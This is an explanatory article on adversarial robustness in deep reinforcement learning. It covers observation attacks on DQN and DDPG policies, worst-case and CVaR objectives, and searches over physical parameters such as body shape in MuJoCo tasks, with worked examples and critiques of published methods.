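# Testing deep reinforcement learning policies with adversarial perturbations, and whether adversarial training makes them robust

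## What can be perturbed in a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the action. Developers mostly train agents in simulators, because real robots are slow and expensive to run and can break when they fall.

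A network trained this way can score very well in its simulator and then fail after a small change, such as a sensor reading slightly high, a more slippery floor, or a shift in a few of the numbers stored inside the network. In their survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022) attribute these failures mainly to overfitting to the training environment. Researchers look for such failures with adversarial attacks, which search for small changes that do a lot of damage. Adversarial training means training or retraining the network while such an attack is running.

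### States, actions and returns

Most of the literature models the learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the possible states s of the world, the actions a available to the agent, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

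Cart-Pole, the simplest test task in this field, makes the parts concrete. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent has to keep the pole upright. Four numbers make up the state: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The standard version, which the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents, allows two actions, a push to the left or a push to the right with a fixed force. (The foundation maintains Gymnasium, the software library that supplies most of these tasks today.)

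A policy π is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action. Its quality is the expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of the rewards in one episode:

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. If the pole leans to the right, a push to the right moves the cart back under it, so that push has the higher Q-value.

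Four training algorithms recur in the experiments. One of them, double deep Q-learning (DDQN), suits tasks with few possible actions. A network estimates Q for each action, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. Training replays stored transitions in random order. The main network picks the next action and a slowly updated copy estimates its value, which reduces plain deep Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values.

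Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles continuous actions such as torques, where an agent can't compare every possible action. An actor network outputs the action, a critic network estimates its Q-value, and training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are on-policy methods, so each update uses only episodes that the current policy has just produced. TRPO explicitly constrains how far each update can move the policy, and PPO gets a similar effect by clipping the objective.

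DDQN and DDPG train a Q-function, which an attacker can use to rate how bad each action would be. TRPO and PPO usually provide only an estimate of how good a state is.

### The control loop and its three targets

An agent at work runs in a loop, and the loop fits on one line:

$$s' = f(s, a; \mu) + \text{noise}, \qquad o = g(s) + \text{noise}, \qquad a = \pi_\theta(o)$$

The first two equations follow *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, by Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues. The function f is the physics, which turns the current state and action into the next state. It depends on the environment parameters μ, constants such as mass, pole length, friction or engine power. The function g is the sensor, which turns the true state s into an observation o. The policy π turns the observation into an action using its weights θ, the trained numbers inside the network. An attacker can change o, μ or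 θ.

An observation attack changes the data an agent receives without changing the state of its environment. In Cart-Pole, for example, the third number in each observation is the pole angle. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* gives a sample starting observation in which this angle is about 0.023 radians, or 1.3 degrees. If an attacker flips that reading to −0.023, the pole itself doesn't move, but the network receives the data of a pole leaning the other way and may push the cart in the wrong direction.

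A test can also perturb the physics or the policy's weights. OCaml's *package fehu*, a third-party copy of the cart-pole task, lists the default constants as a cart mass of 1.0, a pole mass of 0.1, a pole half-length of 0.5 and a push force of 10. Doubling the pole's length leaves every observation accurate, but the same push now has a different effect on the pole, and the network learned to balance the original one. Rounding the policy's weights to fewer digits changes neither the observations nor the physics, but the policy can then choose a different action for the same observation.

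Each of these changes has ordinary causes as well as malicious ones. Observations become inaccurate when sensors drift, lag, get dirty or lose calibration, and someone with access to the data link can alter the readings. Environment parameters differ from those in training mainly because a simulator never matches the robot exactly, but they also change when the robot picks up a load or its joints wear. Moos and colleagues point out that slight deviations in mass or friction can determine whether a policy succeeds, and that policies trained directly on the real system also perform poorly under unfamiliar disturbances.

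Policy weights change when engineers quantize a network, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on a small chip. A memory fault can flip a bit in a stored weight. Attackers can tamper with weights too. Mandlekar and colleagues imagine an attacker who makes a small, unnoticed change to a delivery robot's policy so that the robot brings him the parcel.

Perturbations also differ in timing. An observation attacker can choose a new change at every step, based on the current situation. A change to a robot's mass normally lasts for a whole episode. A corrupted weight can affect every decision until someone reloads the network.

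An attacker without limits could ruin any policy, so studies fix a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, let each number in the observation change by at most ε, which limits the L∞ norm of the perturbation. Mandlekar and colleagues keep each physics constant between 0.5 and 1.5 times its value in the nominal environment, where the policy trained with default parameters. The two budgets have no common scale, so an ε of 0.05 in the observations can't be compared with a 10% change in mass.

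Robustness to observation errors can require a different plan as well as a smoother network. Smoothing helps because part of the problem is a network that reacts too sharply to tiny input changes. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to cross a valley by one of two bridges, one short and narrow, the other long and wide. The short bridge is the better choice in clear weather, but in fog the wide one is better, however smooth the network, because a small error about position is fatal on the narrow bridge. Q-values learned with perfect sensors therefore rank the two bridges wrongly for foggy days.

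Surveys often list more targets. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names five: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Corrupting rewards can affect training, but it doesn't change a finished policy's behaviour at test time because the policy no longer uses them. Corrupting actions still matters at test time, but for the policy it amounts to a change in the physics, because the agent issues one command and the world responds as if to another. Moos and colleagues similarly observe that the outside forces some researchers apply to a simulated body can stand in for a change in mass, gravity or friction.

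### The benchmark tasks

Most of the evidence comes from five simulated tasks, which differ in what counts as failure. In Cart-Pole, the agent earns 1 point for each step that the pole stays up. According to OCaml's *package fehu*, an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The best possible return is therefore 500, while a policy that drops the pole early scores perhaps a few dozen.

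Mountain Car puts a weak car in a valley, with a flag at the top of the right-hand hill. The agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing, and it loses 1 point per step until it arrives. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* gives the whole physics in two lines, where x is position, v is velocity and a is 0, 1 or 2:

$$v' = v + (a-1)\cdot 0.001 - \cos(3x)\cdot 0.0025, \qquad x' = x + v'$$

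The two constants, engine force and gravity, are the μ of this task. At the steepest point of the slope, gravity pulls the car back with 0.0025 per step while the engine supplies 0.001, so the car cannot drive straight up and has to rock back and forth to build momentum. The original task description, which Sentenai's *reinforce-0.0.0.1* (2017) reproduces, counts the task as solved at an average return of −110. A car that never reaches the flag scores minus the time limit. Raising the engine force above 0.0025 makes the rocking unnecessary. If the force is too low, no policy can reach the flag in time, so a policy's failure at an extreme setting may be due to the setting rather than the policy.

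The other three tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. DeepMind acquired it in 2021 and made it open source in 2022, according to the Farama Foundation. Each task uses a two-dimensional body, and each action is a set of torques applied at the joints.

Hopper is a single leg with a torso. The agent controls 3 joints and receives 11 numbers, mostly joint angles and velocities. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* defines the reward per step as 1 point for being "healthy", plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode counts as a fall and ends if the torso drops to a height of 0.7 or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps. A hopper that stands still for all 1,000 steps collects about 1,000 points, compared with the documentation's reward threshold of 3,800 for the task.

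Walker2d has two legs, 6 torques and 17 observed numbers, and uses the same reward formula. It tolerates far more lean. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, the torso may tilt up to 1 radian, about 57 degrees, while its height stays between 0.8 and 2.0. The same page lists a friction of 1.9 for the left foot and 0.9 for the right in versions 2 to 4 of the task; version 5 set both to 1.9. Two papers that report results on "Walker2d" may therefore have used agents trained on different physics, even before any perturbation.

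HalfCheetah also has 6 torques and 17 observed numbers, but a fall doesn't end the episode. In the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the reward is forward speed minus a torque penalty whose weight is a hundred times that of Hopper, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps. A cheetah lying on its back keeps earning zero or negative reward. Failure shows up only as a low return, so counting falls would miss it.

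The three targets also differ greatly in size. In Hopper, an observation has 11 numbers, and researchers usually vary only a handful of environment parameters. An actor network with two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, a common size for DDPG, has about 126,000 weights. A grid search is therefore practical for two physical constants but not for all the weights.

### Worst case, average case and the cases in between

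To call a policy robust one has to say over which environments and by what measure. The strictest answer comes from robust optimization: choose the policy whose return is highest in the environment that suits it least. In symbols,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where 𝒰, the uncertainty set, contains all the transition functions that the designer wants to guard against. Each setting of μ gives one such function, so a range of masses and frictions gives a set of them. One can read the formula as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an opponent then picks the physics.

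Solving this game exactly is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, and so impractical beyond small cases. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, found a tractable version in 2005. According to Moos and colleagues, they assumed that the opponent can choose the transition probabilities for each state-action pair independently. Under this assumption, called rectangularity, dynamic programming finds an optimal policy with only slightly more computation than an ordinary MDP requires.

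The rectangularity assumption makes the worst case pessimistic. A real hopper weighs the same in every state, but a rectangular opponent may make it heavy on take-off and light on landing, or the reverse, whichever hurts more. Much of the later work on robust MDPs has tried to loosen this assumption. The exact methods also need small tables of states or linear structure, as Nakanishi and colleagues note, and do not scale to tasks like Hopper. Deep reinforcement learning therefore approximates the inner minimum by search. The resulting worst-case return is the lowest one the search found, and the true minimum may be lower.

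Even an exact worst case can be the wrong goal. Policies that prepare for the worst tend to be mediocre everywhere else, and Moos and colleagues warn that where the simulator is already close to reality, an ordinary policy performs better on the real system. A softer objective is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which averages over the worst α per cent of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\eta(\pi,\mu)\ \middle|\ \eta(\pi,\mu) \le \beta_\alpha\right]$$

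Here η(π, μ) is the expected return of policy π under environment parameters μ, and β_α is the level below which the lowest α per cent of these returns lie. The max-min objective needs only a list of the possible environments, while CVaR also needs the probability of each one.

Suppose a hopper's torso may have its default mass or be 10, 20 or 30% heavier, each with equal probability, and three policies earn these (invented) returns:

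| Policy | Default | +10% | +20% | +30% | Average | Worst half | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3,600 | 3,400 | 3,000 | 400 | **2,600** | 1,700 | 400 |
| Moderate | 2,900 | 2,700 | 2,500 | 1,100 | 2,300 | **1,800** | 1,100 |
| Cautious | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,650 | **1,500** |

The fast policy has the highest average, although it falls over in one of the four environments. The max-min objective selects the cautious policy, which gives up 1,600 points at the default mass to gain 1,100 at the heaviest. CVaR with α = 50% averages the two worst environments and selects the moderate policy. With α = 100%, CVaR is the plain average, and with α = 25% it is the minimum, because the four environments are equally likely.

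The result also depends on the environments included. Without the heaviest torso, the fast policy wins on all three measures, with a minimum of 3,000. The choice of boundary for the uncertainty set therefore determines much of the result, and a claim of worst-case robustness means little unless that boundary is stated.

### When "parameter uncertainties" means something else

Both objectives in the example are defined over a range of physics settings. The objective for an observation attack instead keeps the physics at its default and takes the minimum over all readings within ε of the true ones. A policy that does well under changes in physics can still do poorly under changes in its observations, and vice versa.

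The usual vocabulary obscures this. Mandlekar and colleagues, for example, use "parameters" both for the policy's weights and for masses and frictions, and they classify a changed mass as "dynamics noise". *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017), probably the best-known paper on the subject, is the most likely to mislead a reader. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues promise robustness to "parameter uncertainties", but they train against an attack that alters only the observations and then test on changed physics. Any gain in such a test is a transfer from one target to another, which the loop equation does not guarantee.

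## Building a gradient attack on what the agent observes

Pattanaik and colleagues adapted their observation attack from a method for fooling image classifiers. An attacker with a network's weights can calculate how each input affects the output, then shift all the inputs slightly in the harmful direction. To attack a policy this way, the attacker must also define harm, because a policy has no correct answers to compare its output with.

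### From image classifiers to game-playing policies

The original method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They start from a linear function, g(x) = w·x, and ask which perturbation η changes its output most if no input may move by more than ε. The answer is to move every input by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. For a neural network they replace the weights with the gradient of the training loss J:

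$$\eta = \epsilon\ \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the input, y the correct label and θ the network's weights. This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one backward pass through the network. It finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier with two classes, and an approximation for more complicated models.

The attack's effect on the output grows with the number of inputs. If a linear function has n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn. An Atari policy that looks at four frames of 84 × 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs, while a Cart-Pole policy has 4. With weights of similar size, the same ε moves the output about 7,000 times as far in the Atari game, so results on images may not hold for robots with a few sensors.

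The first attack on trained policies with this method came from Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They assumed that a trained policy is good at its task and used its own preferred action, a\*, in place of the correct label. If s′ is the altered observation, the attacker tries to increase

$$J_{\text{Huang}}(s') = -\log \pi(a^*\,|\,s')$$

which means making a\* as improbable as possible. Deep Q-learning (DQN) needed one adjustment, because a tiny change in the input usually leaves a DQN agent's choice exactly as it was, and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to e^Q. They did this only to compute the attack, and the agent went on choosing its top action.

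The tests covered four Atari games. An ε of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the image is rounded to the usual 8 bits per pixel, so an attacker would need access to the unrounded numbers. Policies trained with DQN were more vulnerable than those trained with TRPO or with A3C, an actor-critic method. Perturbations computed on one policy also harmed other policies trained for the same game, but did less damage.

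### The worst action, and a naive search for it

In image classification, any wrong label is an error. An agent that gives up its best action may lose almost nothing, because the second-best action is often nearly as good. Pattanaik and colleagues therefore define an attack by the action it promotes. The worst action in the true state s is the one with the lowest Q-value,

$$a_w = \arg\min_a Q(s, a)$$

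and an adversarial attack is any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take a_w.

Their naive attack looks for such perturbations by trial and error. For a DDQN agent in state s it works like this:

1. Record the Q-value of the best action in s.
2. Draw random noise between −0.5 and 0.5, multiply it by ε and add it to s. The result is a candidate observation.
3. Feed the candidate to the agent's network and see which action it selects.
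4. Look up the Q-value of that action in the true state s. Keep the candidate if this value is the lowest so far.
5. Repeat n times, then show the agent the candidate that remains.

Step 4 has to use the true state because the action takes effect there. The procedure is the same for a DDPG agent, except that the actor network selects the action and the critic network rates it.

The noise doesn't quite match the stated budget. Pattanaik and colleagues scale all state variables to run from 0 to 1 and limit the length (the L2 norm) of the perturbation, but the noise can change every variable by up to ε/2 at once. With d inputs, the longest possible noise vector therefore has length ε√d/2. This is ε in Cart-Pole (four inputs), about 0.7ε in Mountain Car (two) and about 1.7ε in Hopper (11), so the naive attack can exceed its budget in Hopper.

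Random search is reasonable when an observation has two or four numbers, because a moderate number of samples covers the neighbourhood well, but it works badly for images. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has, on average, no component along any given direction, so it often has essentially no effect on the output.

### The engineered loss and the gradient step

The second attack replaces blind search with a gradient. Pattanaik and colleagues convert the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, as Huang and colleagues did, but they use a different loss, which the attacker tries to make small:

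$$J(s') = -\log \pi(a_w\,|\,s') = -Q(s', a_w) + \log \sum_a e^{Q(s', a)}$$

They present it as the cross-entropy between the policy and a target distribution that puts all its weight on a_w. The right-hand side follows from the definition of the softmax and shows more clearly that the attacker looks for an observation in which the network's Q-value for a_w is high relative to the others. The action a_w stays fixed throughout because it was determined in the true state.

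The attacker computes the gradient of J at the true observation, divides it by its length to get a direction g, and tries several step lengths along it:

$$g = \frac{\nabla_s J(s)}{\lVert \nabla_s J(s) \rVert_2}, \qquad s_i = s - \epsilon\, n_i\, g, \qquad 0 \le n_i \le 1$$

The n_i are random numbers. Each candidate s_i then goes through steps 3 to 5 of the naive attack, so the attacker still checks which action the agent would take and that action's value in the true state. Trying several lengths helps because the network isn't linear, so the longest step may overshoot a region where the agent would choose a bad action.

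The printed pseudocode omits the ε in this formula and has s_i = s − n_i g. The procedure takes ε as an input but never uses it. The same line appears in *Supplementary for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2019), written for a later version of the paper. Read literally, the line allows steps of length up to 1, the full range of a state variable, at every budget. The published curves depend on the size of the attack, so the code that produced them presumably included ε. Anyone reimplementing the attack from the pseudocode has to add it.

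A third variant uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the same loss. It takes as many gradient steps as the other attacks take samples, then returns the final point without comparing candidates.

### When the two losses disagree

Suppose that an agent has three actions with Q-values of 10, 9 and 0 in the true state, and that the attacker can choose between two altered observations, A and B. The numbers are invented:

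| Observation | π(a₁) | π(a₂) | π(a₃) | Huang's loss, −log π(a₁) | Engineered loss, −log π(a₃) | Likeliest action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | **3.00** | 3.00 | a₂ | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.20 | **0.51** | a₃ | 10 |

Huang's attacker picks A because it gives the higher first loss. The agent then normally takes its second-best action, which is worth 10 − 9 = 1 less than its best. An attacker using the engineered loss picks B because it gives the lower second loss, and the agent then normally takes an action worth 10 less than its best. If the agent instead draws its action at random from these probabilities, the action is worth 1.4 less on average under A and 6.1 less under B.

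The engineered loss doesn't always give the stronger attack, however. For example, the Q-values might instead be 10, 1 and 0, with the two observations giving probabilities of (0.50, 0.05, 0.45) and (0.10, 0.60, 0.30). The engineered loss favours the first observation, because 0.45 is more than 0.30. But a DDQN agent takes the likeliest action, which is still a₁, so the attack has no effect. Huang's loss favours the second observation, which makes the agent take a₂ and lose 9 in value. Raising the probability of the worst action only hurts such an agent if that action becomes the likeliest. The checking step limits this weakness, because it discards candidates that leave the agent's choice unchanged.

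With only two actions, as in Cart-Pole, the losses can't disagree at all. Write p for the probability of the best action at s′. The worst action is then the only other one and has probability 1 − p. Huang's attacker moves uphill on −log p and Pattanaik's moves downhill on −log(1 − p), so their directions are

$$-\frac{\nabla p}{p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}$$

Both are positive multiples of −∇p. After normalization they are identical.

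Any advantage over Huang's attack in Cart-Pole must therefore come from something other than the loss. The most likely source is sampling step lengths and checking each one. The norm may also contribute, because the sign method moves every input by the same amount, whereas an L2-normalized step mostly moves the inputs with the largest gradients. The networks may also differ slightly, since the pseudocode takes the gradient from the slowly updated copy of the Q-network. Mountain Car has three actions, so the loss itself could make a difference there.

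### What the attacks did to trained agents

Pattanaik and colleagues compared the attacks on Cart-Pole and Mountain Car. The gradient attack reduced the reward most, followed by naive sampling. The SGD variant and Huang's attack reduced it less than either.

Checking candidates against the Q-values in the true state explains this ranking better than the engineered loss does, though they present the ranking as evidence for the loss. The two strongest attacks are the only ones that make this check, and the SGD variant, which uses the loss alone, does worse than random noise with the check. Random search also works unusually well on observations of only two or four numbers, so naive sampling would probably rank lower on tasks with more inputs. The paper lacks a fair test of the loss, which would give Huang's attack the same step lengths and the same check.

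Pattanaik and colleagues report their results as curves rather than tables, so the size of the effect is hard to state. They normalize both axes, so a reward of 1 is the average without an attack and a magnitude of 1 is the largest possible value of the state. They don't explain how the reward scale works for Mountain Car, where every return is negative. The comparison also leaves out Hopper and HalfCheetah, so the paper doesn't show how the gradient attack compares with simpler attacks on the DDPG agents for those tasks.

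The same experiment included a second type of learner, which represents its Q-function as a sum of radial basis functions (RBFs), smooth bell-shaped bumps centred on fixed points in the state space. Learning adjusts only the heights of the bumps. This learner's performance fell less under attack than the DDQN agent's.

Pattanaik and colleagues attribute the difference to smoothness. Their deep networks use ReLU units, which make each Q-function piecewise linear with sharp joins, so a small step can cross into a region with a different preferred action. The settings in their appendix support the idea that the RBF learner was smooth. For Cart-Pole, each bump had a variance of 2/9, or a standard deviation of 0.47, on axes that run from 0 to 1. A function built from bumps that wide can hardly change over a distance of a few hundredths unless their heights are very large and of opposite sign.

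Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported that RBF networks resist adversarial examples, but they explained it differently. They argued that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, which lets many tiny input changes add up in one direction. That argument depends on having many inputs and is weak with only two or four, so sharp joins are a more plausible explanation for Cart-Pole.

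Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate smoothness. The RBF learner trained without experience replay or a target network, and it trained for fewer steps in Cart-Pole (40,000 against 50,000) and more in Mountain Car (60,000 against 40,000). Normalizing each agent's reward to its own unattacked reward also hides how well it played before the attack, and an agent that already plays badly has less reward to lose.

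### Continuous actions and the critic's gradient

A DDPG agent outputs torques, so there is no list of actions from which to pick the worst. Pattanaik and colleagues use the critic's Q-value as the attacker's loss and follow its gradient downhill. If U(s) is the actor's output, their gradient is

$$\nabla_s Q(s, U(s)) = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial U}\frac{\partial U}{\partial s}$$

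The first term describes how the value would change if the robot were really in a different state. The second describes how the value changes when a changed observation leads the robot to act differently. An attacker who only alters observations can't directly change the robot's state, so the calculation should leave out the first term.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this a glitch and correct it. They hold the true state s⁰ fixed inside Q and take the gradient only through the action:

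$$s^{k+1} = s^k - \eta\ \text{proj}\left[\nabla_{s^k}\, Q\left(s^0, \pi(s^k)\right)\right]$$

The attacker repeats this for K steps of size η, and the projection keeps the observation within the budget. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version more successful. The original's error is in its search direction, and they note that it still rates its candidates correctly, by Q(s⁰, π(s′)).

A wrong direction can make the attack useless, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the state s be a robot's distance from a target line and let Q(s, a) = −s² − (s + a)², so the ideal action is a = −s. The actor has learned to respond slightly too weakly, with π(s′) = −0.9s′. In the true state s = 1, the agent takes the action −0.9, with value −1.01.

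At this point the two terms of the printed gradient are −2.2 and +0.18, which sum to −2.02, so moving downhill means raising the observation. At 1.1 the agent's action becomes −0.99, which is closer to the ideal, and its value improves to −1.0001. The check rejects every candidate on this line, so the attack finds nothing. The corrected gradient keeps only the +0.18 term, so moving downhill means lowering the observation. At 0.9 the action is −0.81 and the value falls to −1.0361.

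The irrelevant term tends to dominate in well-trained agents. If no small change in the actor's action can raise Q, and the best action isn't at a torque limit, ∂Q/∂U is close to zero at the true observation, so the first term makes up nearly all of the gradient. The corrected gradient therefore also starts out close to zero, which is a good reason to take several steps. Once the observation has moved, the actor's action is no longer the best one and the gradient becomes informative.

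The DDQN attack doesn't have this problem, because the Q-network is itself the policy and the gradient of −log π(a_w | s′) describes only how the observation affects the agent's choice.

PPO agents pose a different difficulty because PPO learns only a state value V(s). Zhang and colleagues extended the attack to PPO by searching for the observation with the lowest V, which they consider a poor substitute. That observation describes a bad situation, but the action that suits it may be harmless in the real one. In their tests with ordinary PPO agents, this attack cut the Hopper return from about 3,168 to 1,799, while random noise cut it only to 2,915. On Walker2d the attack barely lowered the return, from 4,620 to 4,589, and random noise did slightly more damage (4,480). These figures measure only the V-based attack, so they are weak evidence of how strong an attack with a good Q-function would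 be.

### How far the claim of optimality goes

Pattanaik and colleagues state as a theorem that minimizing their loss gives the optimal attack. The proof is short. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, minimizing −log π(a_w | s′) maximizes π(a_w | s′), and they defined an attack as making a_w highly probable. The theorem therefore shows that the loss fits their definition. The claim that the attack makes the agent's return as low as possible is much stronger and requires further assumptions.

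One assumption behind the attack is that the Q-values are accurate. Pattanaik and colleagues say they assume a well-trained agent with Q-values close to optimal, which nobody has proved in general for neural networks. The attack is especially vulnerable to errors in the Q-values because it depends on how they rank bad actions, which a trained agent rarely takes and so has little data on. Zhang and colleagues list dependence on the critic's quality as the first drawback of this type of attack, because a poor critic's gradient doesn't point in a useful direction.

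The proof in the 2019 supplement also assumes that the attacker can reach the target, meaning that the agent takes a_w with probability 1 at the altered observation. A softmax over finite Q-values never gives a probability of exactly 1, and within a small budget the highest attainable probability may be far below it. As the example with Q-values of 10, 1 and 0 shows, pushing towards a_w when it is out of reach can be worse for the attacker than settling for another bad action.

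The most serious gap is that Q-values estimate the return if the agent acts well after the current step, but an attacker who alters every observation tries to prevent that. The supplement's first lemma uses the next state's value without an attack, while the proposition after it uses the value under continued attack. The engineered loss corresponds to the lemma.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attacks myopic. They class Huang's attack as "MinBest", because it minimizes the probability of the best action, and Pattanaik's as "MaxWorst". For both types, they construct small decision problems in which the attack isn't the strongest possible.

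For example, suppose an agent chooses between two rooms and then between two rewards, which are 10 or 0 in the left room and 6 or 5 in the right. An attacker can reverse any of its choices. Without interference, the left room is worth 10 and the right room 6, so going right is the "worst" action. A myopic attacker therefore sends the agent right and then makes it take the 5. A better attacker lets the agent go left and reverses only the second choice, which leaves it with 0. Because each choice has only two options, Huang's attack also sends the agent right and leaves it with 5.

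Sun and colleagues attribute part of the problem to an ambiguity in what "worst action" means, since Q-values depend on what the agent does later. If the values assumed the worst possible behaviour from then on, the left room would be worth 0 and the right room 5, and the rule would give the correct answer here. But Sun and colleagues show that this version fails in other cases, and an attacker who knows only the agent's current policy doesn't have those values. Finding them is itself a reinforcement learning problem, which is why later and stronger attacks train an adversary to plan over many steps.

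## Searching for the physical parameters at which a policy fails

An attacker who changes the physics usually sets the environment parameters μ once, before an episode starts. The policy then runs under them to the end and obtains a single return. The attacker is looking for the μ at which the expected return η(π, μ) is lowest. There is no formula for the expected return of a simulated robot, so the attacker has to estimate it by running episodes. Because starting positions and often the actions are random, each estimate has to average the returns of many episodes. The search methods differ mainly in how many episodes they use and which failures they miss.

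### A controller simple enough to solve exactly

A system with one state variable and one physical constant shows what each method finds and misses. The state x should be zero, but left alone it grows by 20% per step. The policy pushes back in proportion to x:

$$x' = 1.2x + bu, \qquad u = -kx$$

Here b is the strength of the actuator, with a nominal value of 1, and k is the policy's only weight. The episode starts at x = 1, and the cost J is the sum of x² over all steps, so the attacker wants a high cost. Substituting u gives x′ = (1.2 − bk)x. Every step multiplies x by the same factor c = 1.2 − bk, and the cost is a geometric series:

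$$J(b) = \frac{1}{1-c^2} \quad \text{if } |c| < 1, \text{ and infinite otherwise}$$

The loop is stable only for b between 0.18 and 2.0 when k = 1.1, and between 0.17 and 1.83 when k = 1.2. Below the lower limit, the push is too weak to stop the growth. Above the upper limit, each push overshoots zero and leaves x further from it than before.

| b | c for k = 1.1 | Cost | c for k = 1.2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
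| 0.25 | 0.925 | 6.93 | 0.90 | 5.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.73 | 0.60 | 1.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | −0.45 | 1.25 | −0.60 | 1.56 |
| 1.75 | −0.725 | 2.11 | −0.90 | 5.26 |
| 2.0 | −1.00 | infinite | −1.20 | infinite |
| 2.5 | −1.55 | infinite | −1.80 | infinite |

Suppose that the attacker may choose any b from 0.25 to 2.5. A good search should then report the failures at the upper end.

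### Sweeps and random search

A parameter sweep runs the policy on a grid of settings. In the example, a sweep over ten values of b spaced 0.25 apart finds the upper failure for both gains. It also shows more clearly than any other method here that the policy works for all values from 0.25 to 1.75.

The number of episodes in a grid sweep grows exponentially with the number of constants. With 20 values per constant and 50 episodes per setting, a sweep takes 1,000 episodes for one constant, 20,000 for two and 400,000 for three. Sweeping the lengths of Walker2d's seven body parts would take 64 billion. A sweep can also miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow range between two grid points, and it misses any failure that depends on a constant left out of the grid. A sweep is the right choice for one or two constants. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement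 Learning*, swept torso mass and friction separately and then jointly, and Pattanaik and colleagues drew similar heat maps.

Random search draws settings from the allowed range and keeps the worst one. If the policy fails on a share p of the range, n draws all miss the failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With k = 1.1, the policy fails on 22% of the range, so ten draws miss the failure about 8% of the time. If it fails on only 1% of the range, finding a failure with 95% probability takes about 300 draws, or 15,000 episodes at 50 episodes per setting.

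That number doesn't depend on how many constants there are, so random search is better than a grid once there are about three or more. Random search works poorly when a failure requires many constants to change together. If each of 20 constants has to lie in a particular half of its range, only about one draw in a million finds the failure. Random search is still worth running alongside any stronger method, because without it we can't tell whether the stronger method found a rare failure or the policy fails almost everywhere.

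### Black-box optimization

Black-box optimizers choose each new setting based on earlier results, and they need only returns from the simulator. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model of the return as a function of μ, then tries settings where the predicted return is low or very uncertain. It suits slow simulators and real robots, where only a few hundred episodes may be available, but it works poorly beyond a dozen or two constants. Evolutionary methods handle more constants and run easily in parallel, but they need many more episodes.

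Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots*, used differential evolution, a method of the second kind, to look for body shapes that make a walking robot fall. They trained policies with PPO for three MuJoCo robots: Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and a Humanoid. The search could then change the length of every body part by up to a fraction ε, or the thickness of every part, and the changed shape stayed fixed for the episode. It works like this:

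1. Draw a population of random shapes within the budget. Walker2d had 14, Ant 26 and Humanoid 38.
2. For each shape, build a mutant by taking the most harmful shape so far and adding a multiple of the difference between two randomly chosen members.
3. Mix the two, taking each body part from the mutant with a probability of about 0.7 and otherwise from the existing shape.
4. Run 50 episodes with the mixed shape and 50 with the existing one, and keep whichever earns less.
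5. Repeat for 100 generations.

Taken literally, this costs 140,000 episodes for each attack on Walker2d and 380,000 for each on the Humanoid. (Storing the old shapes' returns would halve both numbers.)

Changes in length of up to 5% reduced Walker2d's reward by 82% and Ant's by 60%. Changes in thickness did less damage to Walker2d and had a negligible effect on Ant. The Humanoid was vulnerable to both, losing a significant part of its reward at 1% and almost all of it at 10%.

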